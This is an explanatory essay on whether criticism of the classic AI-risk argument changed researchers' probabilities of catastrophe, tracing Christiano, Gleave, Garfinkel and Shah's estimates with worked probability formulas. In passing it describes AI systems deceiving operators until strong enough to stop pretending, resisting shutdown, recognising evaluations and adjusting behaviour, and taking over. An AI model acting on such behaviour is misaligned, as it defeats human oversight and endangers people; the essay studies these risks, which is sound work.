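# Did Criticism of the Classic AI Risk Argument Change Safety Researchers' Own Probabilities of Catastrophe? The Evidence from 2018 to 2022

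## The argument, the three criticised premises, and what a weaker premise does to a probability

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many people in the field think AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. This would include a world in which billions of people live on but have lost any say over their future.

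The best-known case for expecting such a catastrophe comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the subject since the early 2000s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set it out at length. People in the field came to call it the classic argument. From 2018 on, several of their colleagues criticised its premises one at a time, and most of these critics kept working on AI risk. Many researchers also estimate the probability of catastrophe, so their estimates can be compared with their doubts about the argument.

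### The classic argument

In a 2012 book chapter, Muehlhauser and Helm put the core of the argument in two sentences. A self-improving AI could grow so powerful that people would be unable to keep it from reaching its goals, and if those goals differed from human ones, the outcome could be disastrous. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People build an AI system that is good at improving AI systems, itself included.
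2. Each improvement makes the next one easier, so the system passes suddenly from around or below human ability to far above it.
3. The system pursues a fixed goal single-mindedly. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so the system acquires resources and resists shutdown.
4. The goal is slightly wrong, because nobody knows how to specify human values completely.
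5. Nobody can stop the system, and a future optimised for a slightly wrong goal contains almost nothing that people value.

No single text states the argument for everyone who accepts some version of it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the field gives its critics no standard argument to answer, and they treat a recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares as the closest thing to a canonical case. The five steps are a reconstruction, and individual researchers have always emphasised different ones.

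Most of the criticism targeted three premises in these steps. The sudden leap in step 2 leaves no time to practise on weaker systems and no rival strong enough to check the leader. The single-minded pursuit of a goal in step 3 explains why a capable system would work against people at all. The fragility of human values in steps 4 and 5 means that a small mistake leads to a total loss.

### Takeoff

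In this field, "takeoff" means the passage from AI near human level to AI far above it. A discontinuous takeoff is a sudden jump with no useful systems in between, while in a gradual takeoff weaker versions of dangerous systems come first. The older labels were "fast" and "slow", and the 2020 essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* records the switch to talk of continuity. The newer terms are better because a gradual takeoff can still be over in a few years.

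*Superintelligence* depends on the discontinuous version, and Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) calls the assumption of a jump crucial to the book's reasoning. The most influential attack on that assumption was *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI. Christiano argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a machine before the machine itself, because the worse version is easier to build. He also argued that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, with almost as much economic growth and military power. He concluded that incredibly powerful AI would arrive in a world that very powerful AI had already transformed.

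In a short companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano also gave a measurable definition of slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. At 3 percent annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent annual growth and doubling in one year requires 100 percent, so even "slow" takeoff is far outside modern experience.

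Humans are the obvious counterexample. Chimpanzee brains are much like human ones, but only humans have built things like nuclear plants, which suggests that a small change in design can have an enormous effect. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for this kind of usefulness. Evolution produces smooth change in what it selects for, but other traits may jump. AI developers optimise directly for usefulness, so it should increase more steadily.

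Yudkowsky replied at length in a commentary that he and Christiano later published together (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He grants that there will always be some precursor, but denies that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the impact. The first nuclear reactor had a predecessor an hour earlier that was almost critical and produced no useful power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, contained only a little that was new and still broke the trend in playing strength. He adds that a smooth rise in ability could produce an abrupt change in behaviour, because an AI able to hide only 95 percent of what it does from its operators has reason to do nothing suspicious until it can hide everything. He thinks the case of the chimpanzees shows that somewhere in the space of possible designs a small step yields a very general intelligence,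 whatever evolution was selecting for. He expects world output to stay on trend until everything ends.

The central disagreement is whether small differences in capability produce small differences in effect. Christiano argues from the history of technology that in fields with a lot of money and many workers, most progress is gradual by most measures, and he sees no good reason to make AI an exception. This is a sound reason to lower the probability of a jump, but only weak grounds for ruling one out, which Christiano did not do. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave fast takeoff about one chance in three, and he gave the more extreme world that Yudkowsky describes 10 to 20 percent.

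Ben Garfinkel, in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, judged the essay pretty influential in shifting views within the community, though he saw no clear reason why someone could not have written it in the mid-2000s. Some readers reported shifting towards gradual takeoff, but at least one shifted away from it, having expected a stronger case from Christiano.

Gradual takeoff, as the essay describes it, could still be dangerous. Christiano thought it would allow time to experiment with safety methods and for policymakers to respond, but only a few years, in a world changing so quickly that people could easily fail. It could also be harder to handle than a sudden takeoff in some ways, since a well-designed superintelligent system might have to compete with badly designed ones already in use. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* adds a reason from the history of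 dangerous technology. People can examine and call off a single experiment if they can identify it as the source of danger, as with the first atomic bomb, but when capabilities grow slowly, researchers are more likely to take each small step without examining the risk carefully.

### Goal-directedness

A system is goal-directed to the degree that it acts as though it were pursuing a stable objective across situations. One reason to expect this of advanced AI came from mathematics. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny each time to swap a fruit for one they prefer. A trader can repeat the same three swaps indefinitely, collecting a penny each time. Coherence arguments generalise this example to show that anyone who breaks certain rules of consistent choice follows a strategy that is never better than some alternative and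 is certain to be worse in at least one situation. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then shows that anyone whose choices among gambles obey the rules behaves as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, which is a numerical scoring of outcomes. On this reasoning, a very intelligent system would avoid such losses and so would look like a maximiser of expected utility, the kind of system the classic argument describes as dangerous.

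Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, attacked the last inference in 2018. His essay, *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, rests on a very short construction. Take any system whatever and write down its policy, the rule that fixes which action it takes after each possible history of events. Now define a utility function over histories *h* and actions *a*:

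U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The system earns the full score at every step and any other policy earns less, so the system maximises U. This is true of a chess program and of a robot that only twitches. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, we cannot tell from the fact that a system maximises one whether it will seize resources or resist being switched off. The conclusion that the system is dangerous also requires the premise that its preferences concern outcomes in the world, which the theorem does not establish.

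The proof is correct, and Shah's opponents mostly accept it, but they dispute how much it weakens the argument. One reply is that training supplies the missing premise, because developers reward systems for results and a system that runs in circles gets poor results. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, defends a middle position. She argues that coherence still exerts pressure towards goal-directedness, though it remains unclear how strong the pressure is and whether it affects systems that have no goals to begin with. A later essay, *There are no coherence theorems*, goes further than Shah and denies that theorems of the required kind exist.

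Shah's 2018 essay rejected the claim that intelligence by itself implies goal-directedness, but left the claim that people are particularly likely to build goal-directed systems for a separate essay. He later wrote that he did think people were likely to build them, and that he had only denied that the theorems supported this. A reader who accepts everything in the 2018 essay could therefore expect goal-directed AI as confidently as before, but for a different reason.

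Experiments on actual systems have since begun to bear on the premise. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split the errors of leading reasoning models into bias, the systematic part, and variance, the inconsistent part, to find out whether failing systems pursue wrong goals or behave incoherently. The interpretation of their results is disputed. In the discussion around *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one criticism was of the supporting argument that true optimisers make up a vanishingly small share of all possible systems. The objection was that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, and that training does not pick systems at random.

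### Fragility of value

Yudkowsky stated the third premise in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals guiding it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He reasoned that human value has many components and that losing a single one can ruin everything. His best example is boredom. An optimiser with every human value except the wish for variety might find the one best experience and repeat it until the stars burned out.

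Grace questioned in 2019 how fragile human values are, and the debate that followed brought out an assumption in the premise about how hard the system optimises. If two systems have the same flawed model of human values, one that optimises it to the extreme is much more dangerous than one that chooses actions the model rates as merely good. Whether a small error ruins the future therefore depends on factors such as how hard the system optimises, how much power it has and whether people can still correct it.

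In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith builds this condition into his definition of the premise, which is that slightly different value systems lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. The theoretical reasons for the premise are not specific to machines. Without further assumptions, they also imply that two humans with slightly different values would each have to regard the other's ideal future as nearly worthless, a conclusion that people who use the premise may not want. Carlsmith also argues that where takeover is easy, the case for expecting it does not need value fragility, because an AI with many easy paths to power may take one even if small errors in values are usually harmless. For anyone who agrees, giving up the fragility premise lowers the estimated risk only a little.

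### Attempts to test or restate the whole case

Others examined the whole argument. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in London, argued for measured scepticism about how much of the movement's effort AI risk deserved. He took the examination further in a long interview, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Its subjects include the "brain in a box" picture, in which a single very capable system appears in a world otherwise much like the present, and what follows if progress is smooth.

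Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, tried to rebuild the case on better foundations in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of abilities humans have. Ngo starts from what he calls the second species argument, that people control the world because they are more intelligent than other animals, and that they could lose that control to more intelligent machines. He concludes by setting out the argument in four steps: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; these AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals; those goals will by default conflict with what people want; and such agents would end up in control of humanity's future.

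Ngo keeps most of the classic conclusions but supports them with different premises. He does not mention a sudden jump in any of the four steps. He argues that goal-directedness comes from training, because many training environments reinforce it and goals sometimes widen in scope as systems generalise, so Shah's proof does not apply to it. The goals go wrong, in his account, because human desires are complex and nuanced and existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate, which is a claim about engineering as much as about the nature of value. By 2019 observers, including Adamczewski and Ngo himself, had already noticed that the arguments were shifting, and that January Ngo counted at least six distinct arguments for AI safety.

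### What a stated probability refers to

A catastrophe probability is a person's stated estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The number means little without its date, the exact event it refers to and any conditions attached.

Some estimates cover extinction alone, and others cover existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and is therefore at least as probable. Some cover all future time, others only this century, and Carlsmith's six-step calculation of the risk runs only to 2070. Some estimates are also conditional on somebody building advanced AI, and some on there being no longtermist intervention, meaning no work on the problem by people motivated by the long-run future.

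A researcher can honestly give very different probabilities for the same beliefs, depending on the question. In an invented example, she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that advanced AI arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 20 percent chance that it causes an existential catastrophe by the end of that year. Asked about the risk by 2070, she says 10 percent (0.5 × 0.2). Asked about the risk assuming advanced AI arrives by then, she says 20 percent. If half of those catastrophes would leave survivors, her figures for extinction are 5 and 10 percent. If she also believes that safety work has already cut the risk by a third, her 20 percent would have been 30 percent without that work. A reader who saw the 30 percent in one year and the 5 percent in another might report a sixfold fall, even though her views had not changed.

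### How a weaker premise changes the number

Let *q* be the chance that takeoff is discontinuous. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if it is, and *b* the chance of catastrophe if it is not. Then the total probability of catastrophe is

P = *q*·*a* + (1 − *q*)·*b*.

This is the law of total probability for two cases, exactly one of which must be true. All four numbers must concern the same event, period and conditions.

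A hypothetical researcher starts with *q* = 0.6, *a* = 0.70 and *b* = 0.05. The researcher thinks a jump is more likely than not, expects it to end badly, and regards gradual progress as fairly safe. After reading Christiano, the researcher cuts *q* to 0.2. In the last row of the table, the researcher has also raised *b* to 0.35 after thinking harder about how a gradual takeoff might go wrong.

| Researcher's view | *q* | *a* | *b* | Risk through a jump | Risk through gradual takeoff | P |
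|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the criticism | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| A jump looks less likely | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Gradual takeoff also looks more dangerous | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

The first change cuts the total by more than half. The second raises it almost to its original level, and the gradual case now accounts for two thirds of the risk, up from less than a twentieth at the start. To restore the original 0.44 exactly, *b* would have to rise to 0.375.

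If *a* and *b* stay fixed, P changes by the gap between them (*a* − *b*) times the change in *q*. In the invented example the gap is 0.65 and *q* falls by 0.4, so P falls by 0.26. A researcher who started with *b* = 0.60 would have a gap of only 0.10, so the same drop in confidence in sudden takeoff would lower P from 0.66 to 0.62, a fall of 4 percentage points instead of 26. If *b* is fixed and lower than *a*, even disproving the jump altogether would lower P only to *b*.

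In February 2018, at the start of the debate, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* that the world could be taken over without a step change in anything, but that this seemed less likely. Her view implies that *a* is larger than *b* but leaves open the size of the gap, which determines how much a researcher's total ought to fall.

Criticism of goal-directedness or of fragility enters the formula through *a* and *b*. If Shah's essay persuaded the original researcher to lower *a* from 0.70 to 0.50, P would drop by 0.6 × 0.20, or 0.12. But if the researcher believed in goal-directed AI because companies will want systems that carry out long projects, and not because of the theorems, Shah could be entirely right and *a* would stay at 0.70. Refuting an argument lowers a probability only to the extent that the probability depended on that argument. Since people seldom publish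 the reasons for their probabilities, we can't tell from the criticism alone how much it should have changed them.

### Three possible results

The simplest outcome is a lower total probability, which results when doubts about a premise reduce the estimated risk from one route to catastrophe (such as sudden takeover, gradual loss of control, war or misuse) and no other risk replaces it. Good evidence of this would be two estimates by the same person, of the same event under the same conditions, made before and after the criticism, where the second is lower and the person gives the criticism as the reason. Without that stated reason, anything else that happened in between could explain the fall. Averages from surveys in different years are weaker evidence, because the average in a fast-growing field may change as new people join, even if nobody changes their mind.

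In the last row of the table, the total hardly changes, but the risk comes from completely different routes. This is reattribution. In May 2019, Adamczewski described a corresponding change in the arguments, in which Christiano and Grace no longer relied on the jump but still worried about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, while others pointed to misuse or to war between great powers. Because reattribution leaves the total nearly the same, it can only be detected from estimates broken down by route at two dates or, failing that, from a respondent's own account of having moved risk from one route to another.

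People who stop expecting a jump may reattribute the risk to gradual takeoff because they have to think seriously about it for the first time and find real dangers there. They may also do so because they are attached to the conclusion and look for new support when the old argument fails. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Ngo offered three explanations for the shift in arguments. One was that readers had misinterpreted the original proponents, or that only the emphasis had changed. He thought either of the other two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, and he doubted that any single explanation accounted for most of the shift.

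The remaining possibility is that neither the total probability nor its division among the routes changes. This could happen because a researcher read the criticism and rejected it, as Yudkowsky rejected Christiano's. It could also happen because a researcher accepted the criticism but had never relied on the premise, either because *q* was low from the start or because *a* and *b* were close together. Since neither researcher's probability of catastrophe would change, we could tell them apart only by asking both about takeoff itself before and after they read the criticism.

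## What researchers who doubted the classic argument estimated: Christiano, Gleave and Garfinkel

In 2019 researchers at AI Impacts, mainly Asya Bergal and Robert Long, interviewed five people about takeoff and the risk from advanced AI. Three worked on AI safety: Christiano, Shah and Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. The other two were the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the economist Robin Hanson. AI Impacts chose people who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would be safe. Bergal (2019) calls the series an "AI optimism project" in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*.

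Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, wrote that all five researchers seemed to expect takeoff without a discontinuity. Their optimism often came from the belief that AI would develop gradually and that people would fix problems as they found them. Bergal also noticed that these mostly technical researchers gave many non-technical reasons, for example that AI developers would stop and correct a faulty system instead of patching and re-releasing it, and that AI advances through many small improvements. Bergal thought economists or sociologists might be better placed than safety researchers to judge such claims.

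In the earlier formula, believing that progress will be gradual lowers *q*, the chance of a jump, and believing that people will correct their mistakes lowers *b*, the chance of catastrophe without a jump. The interviewees believed both, so doubt about the jump was only part of the reason for their optimism. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, tended to reject both beliefs. Bergal's impression was that they expected fast and possibly discontinuous progress, and thought developers would have incentives to work around a problem and carry on.

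We cannot infer from the interviews how common this optimism was among people who expected gradual takeoff, because anyone who expected gradual takeoff and still thought catastrophe likely would not have been on the list.

### Christiano in 2019

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, held on 13 August 2019, Christiano estimated that failure to align AI makes the future about 10 percent worse in expectation. He said he had made the number up. He was confident only that it was below 50 percent, and he thought it would be above 10 percent if AI arrived soon.

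The estimate covers one kind of failure, in which people try to build an AI that does what they want but end up with one that isn't trying to. Christiano said it left out most of what people normally worry about. He also did not consider it his problem if a well-behaved AI later built a badly behaved successor, because the first AI would be smarter than him and better placed to prevent that.

Christiano started from a low number and asked how far the arguments for pessimism should raise it. He started low partly because developers will presumably try to build AI that does what they want. He also argued that few things can reduce the expected value of the future by a tenth, because a hundred independent hazards of that size would leave only about 1/38,000 of it (0.9¹⁰⁰).

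Christiano saw two main arguments on the other side. A system with bad aims might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, so developers could not tell it from a good one. Developers might also have no test for whether an action was right, and so no way to select systems that act rightly. He put the odds that there is a real problem at about two to one. He was less impressed by the claim, close to the fragility premise, that good goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals. He pointed out that programs that do your taxes are also a tiny fraction of all possible programs, and people manage to write them.

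Christiano saw several ways to escape disaster even if the problem is real. He called them "saving throws", after the dice rolls that let a player in a role-playing game avoid harm. Ordinary trial and error might be enough. Researchers might solve the whole problem on paper in advance, which he gave at least one chance in three. People might decline to build systems that would destroy everything they value. An unaligned AI might also not be so bad, though he said this possibility accounted for little of his optimism.

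For a rough calculation, Christiano's two-in-three chance that the problem is real can be combined with a two-in-three chance that nobody solves it on paper and two invented figures, a one-in-two chance that trial and error fails and a one-in-two chance that people build the systems anyway. If the four are independent, the chance that everything goes wrong is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 11 percent. Christiano warned that they are not independent. The risk could be higher because a civilisation too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to fail to coordinate, or lower because a little success in several places can add up to enough.

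Very little of this depends on refuting the classic premises. Christiano's main disagreement with MIRI was about how much anyone could conclude from the evidence so far. In his experience, researchers often fail at a problem several times and then solve it within ten years, so he inferred little about the difficulty of alignment from early failures. He thought MIRI's researchers treated plausible arguments as nearly conclusive.

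He also explained why a 10 percent risk was large enough to work on. If good preparation could cut the risk to 5 percent, and one more person could contribute a thousandth of that reduction, that person would improve the expected value of the future by one part in 20,000.

### Value lost and probability

Shah summarised four of the interviews in his Alignment Newsletter, and some readers objected to Christiano's claim that few things can reduce the future's value by a tenth. One asked why the future could not be that bleak.

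A defender of the argument asked readers to imagine two kinds of world, a "fragile" one facing a hundred hazards that each remove a tenth of its value and a "robust" one facing none. Robust worlds contain about 10,000 times as much expected value, so they should dominate the calculation for anyone unsure which kind they live in.

The objectors replied that even if most of the expected value lies in robust worlds, that doesn't make those worlds likely. Someone falling from a 90-storey building will almost certainly die, even though most of their expected utility lies in the unlikely cases where a net is waiting. Defenders answered that people should still plan as if their world were robust, because their efforts would probably achieve nothing in a fragile one. Another reader pointed out that if robust worlds turn out well whatever anyone does, effort is useful only in fragile ones.

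One reader accepted Christiano's argument but wanted the summaries to call his numbers "value-conditioned probabilities". Another objected to using the word "probability" for them at all.

The objectors are right about comparing estimates of catastrophe, though the defence may be right about how to choose what to work on. The probability of an AI catastrophe can differ greatly from the share of expected value lost to AI risk. Suppose that half of possible worlds are robust and half are fragile. In robust worlds, AI causes a catastrophe 10 percent of the time and nothing else goes wrong. In fragile worlds, AI causes a catastrophe 90 percent of the time, and even when it doesn't, other hazards destroy 99 percent of the future's value. The probability of an AI catastrophe is then 50 percent. If a perfect future is worth 1, AI risk lowers the expected value from 0.505 to 0.4505, a loss of about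 11 percent.

The measures also differ if catastrophes are partial. A 20 percent chance of losing half the future's value is an expected loss of 10 percent. Christiano's 10 percent could therefore be consistent with a considerably higher probability of catastrophe, but he did not give that probability in the interview. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* accurately describes what he estimated, but lists the figure in a column headed "Probability" beside other people's estimates of the chance of extinction.

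### Christiano's later estimates

Two years later Christiano told Filan (2021) that failure to align AI made the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. This estimate uses the same measure as his 2019 one and is the same or slightly higher.

In April 2023 Christiano published a fuller breakdown in a blog post, *My views on "doom"*. It gives ordinary probabilities and separates AI takeover from other ways of ruining the future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

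| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| – by systems that humans build | 15% |
| – by later systems that AIs build | 7% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| **Total** | **46%** |

He thought most people would die in about half of the takeovers. He also wrote that these were best guesses and that he gave different numbers on different days, usually without new evidence.

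Most of the difference between Christiano's 10 percent in 2019 and his 46 percent in 2023 comes from what he was counting rather than from increased worry. The 2019 figure excluded war, dystopia and the later systems that AIs build, so its closest counterpart in 2023 is the 15 percent he gave for takeover by systems that humans build. The remaining gap may not reflect any change of mind either, because one figure measures lost value and the other a probability.

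By 2026 there was clearly a change. That November Christiano, who had since founded the Alignment Research Center and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. He began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped governments would lower the risk by slowing development, but thought it would still be exceptionally high. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the US military.

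Christiano put the risk of AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In an interview the same month, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimated a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. This second estimate is the chance that such a system exists, not that AI takes over.

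The 50 percent estimate is conditional on development at full speed and the 22 percent estimate from 2023 is not, so we can't simply subtract one from the other. But 10 percent for a single year is nearly half of his earlier estimate for the total probability of takeover.

The reason he gave in Toronto was recent developments in the field. Wells quotes him as saying that people following it closely had found the past three to six months extremely alarming, and had seen roughly what one might expect shortly before something very bad. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also said in the lectures that AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

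Both points match what he told AI Impacts in 2019, when he said that the risk would be higher if AI came soon and that he would worry more if systems behaved well only to win trust. His expectations about timing had also changed a lot. In late 2023, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he had given advanced AI a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40 percent chance by 2040.

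His reasons for the higher number therefore concern timing and how actual systems behave, and they are consistent with his 2018 argument that weaker versions of a dangerous system come first. He now expects events to move very fast, and Patel's summary describes an "intelligence explosion", a phrase from the classic argument, but a fast takeoff can still be continuous.

### Gleave

Gleave spoke to AI Impacts two weeks after Christiano. In *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), he was more critical of the classic argument than Christiano was, and he gave numbers that look much higher.

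Gleave's main complaint was about the step from "there is a superintelligent AI" to "humans die". To destroy humanity, an AI would have to outwit all the people working together against it. Those people would know a good deal about how it worked, and it would start without property or legal protection. Gleave could imagine an AI succeeding anyway if it were vastly more capable than people, if people handed it power, or if civilisation were easier to destroy than anyone thinks. But he thought nobody had properly explained this step. He also saw little reason to expect discontinuous progress, though he found very fast exponential growth plausible. When Long asked him to weigh his reasons for optimism, he gave about 40 percent of the weight to his doubts about the arguments, and most of the rest to the expectation that AI researchers would deal with the problems themselves.

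Gleave put about 10 percent on safety being as hard as MIRI suggests, so that any system not designed from mathematical principles is unsafe and actively deceives its makers. He put 20 to 30 percent on developers solving the problem by default unless they are completely careless. The rest of his probability went to the cases in between, where safety work might make a difference.

Bergal then asked how likely it was that advanced AI "poses a significant risk of harm" in a world without a separate safety movement. Gleave said 60 to 70 percent, assuming somebody builds advanced AI. He thought safety work growing at its current rate might lower this to 30 to 40 percent, and that in the best case it might fall to 10 to 20 percent.

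Someone who finds the arguments unconvincing can still give 30 to 40 percent, even after years of safety work, because Bergal's question is about whether a significant risk exists, which is a much weaker condition than an existential catastrophe. The question does not specify how large the risk is or what kind of harm it involves. If "significant" meant a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, for example, a 35 percent chance of such a risk would contribute only 3.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe.

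Gleave's other remarks support the weaker reading. He said he was reasonably optimistic that things would work out even with no safety community, which is hard to reconcile with a 60 to 70 percent chance of disaster in that situation. The 10 percent figure is about how hard the technical problem is, and many easier versions of the problem could still cause serious harm if people neglected them. That figure may also explain why his best case is no better than 10 to 20 percent, since he thought nobody would solve the hardest version in time.

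Gleave didn't give a probability of existential catastrophe in the interview, and we can't work one out from what he said. AI Impacts' list of estimates, last revised in December 2023, still gave the 30 to 40 percent from this interview as his most recent estimate.

### Garfinkel

Ben Garfinkel's estimates are far lower and refer to a more clearly defined event. In a question-and-answer session after his long interview, he put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI in the next century at 0.1 to 1 percent. He believed this was at the low end for people working on AI safety and governance, though not uniquely low. In a later review of Carlsmith's report on the risk from power-seeking AI, he gave about 0.4 percent for a catastrophe of that kind by 2070. This second estimate covers fewer routes to catastrophe and a shorter period, and is compatible with the first.

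He argued that people would accidentally build an AI that killed everyone only if training methods that looked promising produced murderous systems, and nobody noticed anything seriously wrong with those methods until such a system existed.

Garfinkel doubted the first because an AI's goals and abilities develop together during training. If someone trained a cleaning robot purely to minimise dust, its bad behaviour would be obvious before it could turn a doorknob, let alone take over the world. He also rejected the inference that we will probably build something dangerous because most possible goals are dangerous. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but engineers do not choose designs at random.

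His doubt about the second depends on progress being gradual. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, he mentioned a robotic gripper that had learned to look as though it was holding an object when it was not. He reasoned that if training often produces deception, people will catch some of the millions of systems deceiving them, even if nine lies in ten succeed. They should therefore see many failed or minor deceptions before any system is capable of a catastrophic one.

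One participant in the question-and-answer session objected that an AI might look perfectly aligned while it was weak, because no training environment resembles being the most powerful agent on Earth. The participant also suggested that a lead of a few months might let one system pull ahead. Garfinkel replied that there would be countless training runs over several years, producing systems of intermediate ability, rather than a single decisive run. He conceded that a more discontinuous scenario would be more dangerous, and that he was unsure how uneven progress would have to be for one group to get far ahead. He also did not expect rival AIs to protect people by keeping one another in check, just as endangered gorillas should not count on wars between human communities to save them.

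The gap between *a* and *b* is therefore wide for Garfinkel, so rejecting the jump should lower his total a great deal, and by his own account it did. When Lempel asked how much less weight he gave the AI risk argument than a year and a half earlier, Garfinkel said his probability of an existential safety failure had dropped by roughly an order of magnitude. His concern about other routes had risen, but not enough to offset the drop.

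A reader later suggested that Garfinkel must have started at 1 to 10 percent, and he called the reader's numbers "pretty reasonable". The inference is slightly imprecise, because the tenfold drop concerned safety failures, while the 0.1 to 1 percent covers every way AI might cause a catastrophe.

Garfinkel still thought AI risk deserved a lot of work. He compared his position to finding a doubtful assumption and some missing steps in a published mathematical proof. The reader should stop relying on the proof, but the theorem may still be true. He thought a poorly supported warning of existential catastrophe called for serious effort to find out whether it was correct, and that even a probability of 0.1 to 1 percent was more than enough to justify that effort. He would encourage a machine learning researcher to consider working on safety, but he would not encourage a biologist already inclined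 to work on preventing pandemics to switch.

In Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023), Garfinkel added a reason to pay special attention to accidents. People living at the start of the agricultural or industrial revolution could probably have done little about its long-term effects, because whoever adopted the new methods gained a competitive advantage. He thought an AI system getting out of control was a different kind of problem, whose outcome might depend more on what people did.

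### Changes of mind and changes of membership

Garfinkel is the only one of the three who said at the time that his probability had fallen because he had lost confidence in the classic argument. His evidence is weakened by the fact that he gave the earlier figure from memory, after changing his mind. Christiano told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, that his picture of alignment had changed greatly over six years because some of his earlier reasoning had been wrong. Without a number from the beginning of that period, we can't tell how this affected his estimate of the risk. Gleave explained why he was more optimistic than his colleagues, which doesn't show that he had become more optimistic.

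In the question-and-answer session, Garfinkel also said he was pretty confident that the wider community's average views had shifted over the previous three years, with less belief in discontinuous progress and "less of a doom-y vibe". Another participant disagreed, recalling that most people they knew who had a considered view in 2017 still held roughly the same one. They said that staff at leading organisations were already saying that summer that something else had replaced the Bostrom–Yudkowsky picture, months before Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*. This participant thought the community's membership had changed, as younger researchers who mostly agreed with Christiano arrived and became prominent, and named Shah, Gleave and Garfinkel as examples. A third participant, who had also been there, sided with Garfinkel, but all three were relying on memory.

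## Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris: similar views on takeoff, a tenfold difference in risk

Shah spoke to AI Impacts on 6 August 2019. He gave one number for the risk in general and another for the risk if takeoff is discontinuous, so we can put his estimates into the formula P = *q*·*a* + (1 − *q*)·*b*. Eight months later he discussed many of the same questions on a podcast with Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI. Both thought that gradual takeoff was more likely than discontinuous takeoff and that the coherence argument failed, but Shlegeris's probability of catastrophe was ten times Shah's.

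### Shah's estimates in 2019

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Bergal asked how likely things were to go well without further work by safety researchers. Shah said 80 to 90 percent, then settled on about 90. He added that 90 felt far too confident, since nobody can predict the future, but still felt like the right number.

The other 10 percent covers human extinction caused by AI systems that work against people in pursuit of their own goals. It leaves out another possibility Shah raised, in which AI systems never deceive people, but people hand them more and more of the economy until humans have no say in the future. He said this still seemed entirely possible and would effectively be an existential catastrophe. The estimate also assumes that the AI safety field vanishes, but that its past work and the conscientious researchers elsewhere in AI remain. It was Shah's own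 view, before any adjustment for other researchers' views.

Shah's most important reason was gradual takeoff. If AI improves step by step, systems will fail in lesser ways before any of them can cause extinction, and Shah expected researchers to fix the underlying problem instead of hiding the symptom. For example, he said, the discovery that AI systems were often unfair had led to a great deal of research on fairness. He also thought that an AI could hardly cause extinction without deceiving people, because they would otherwise switch it off. He would be very surprised if nobody had caught a weaker system deceiving people first.

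He called his other reasons sketchier. One was that more capable systems would probably learn concepts people use, such as objects, causes and deception, because these are useful for understanding the world. Researchers looking inside a network might then find a part that responds when one person in a dialogue is deceiving another.

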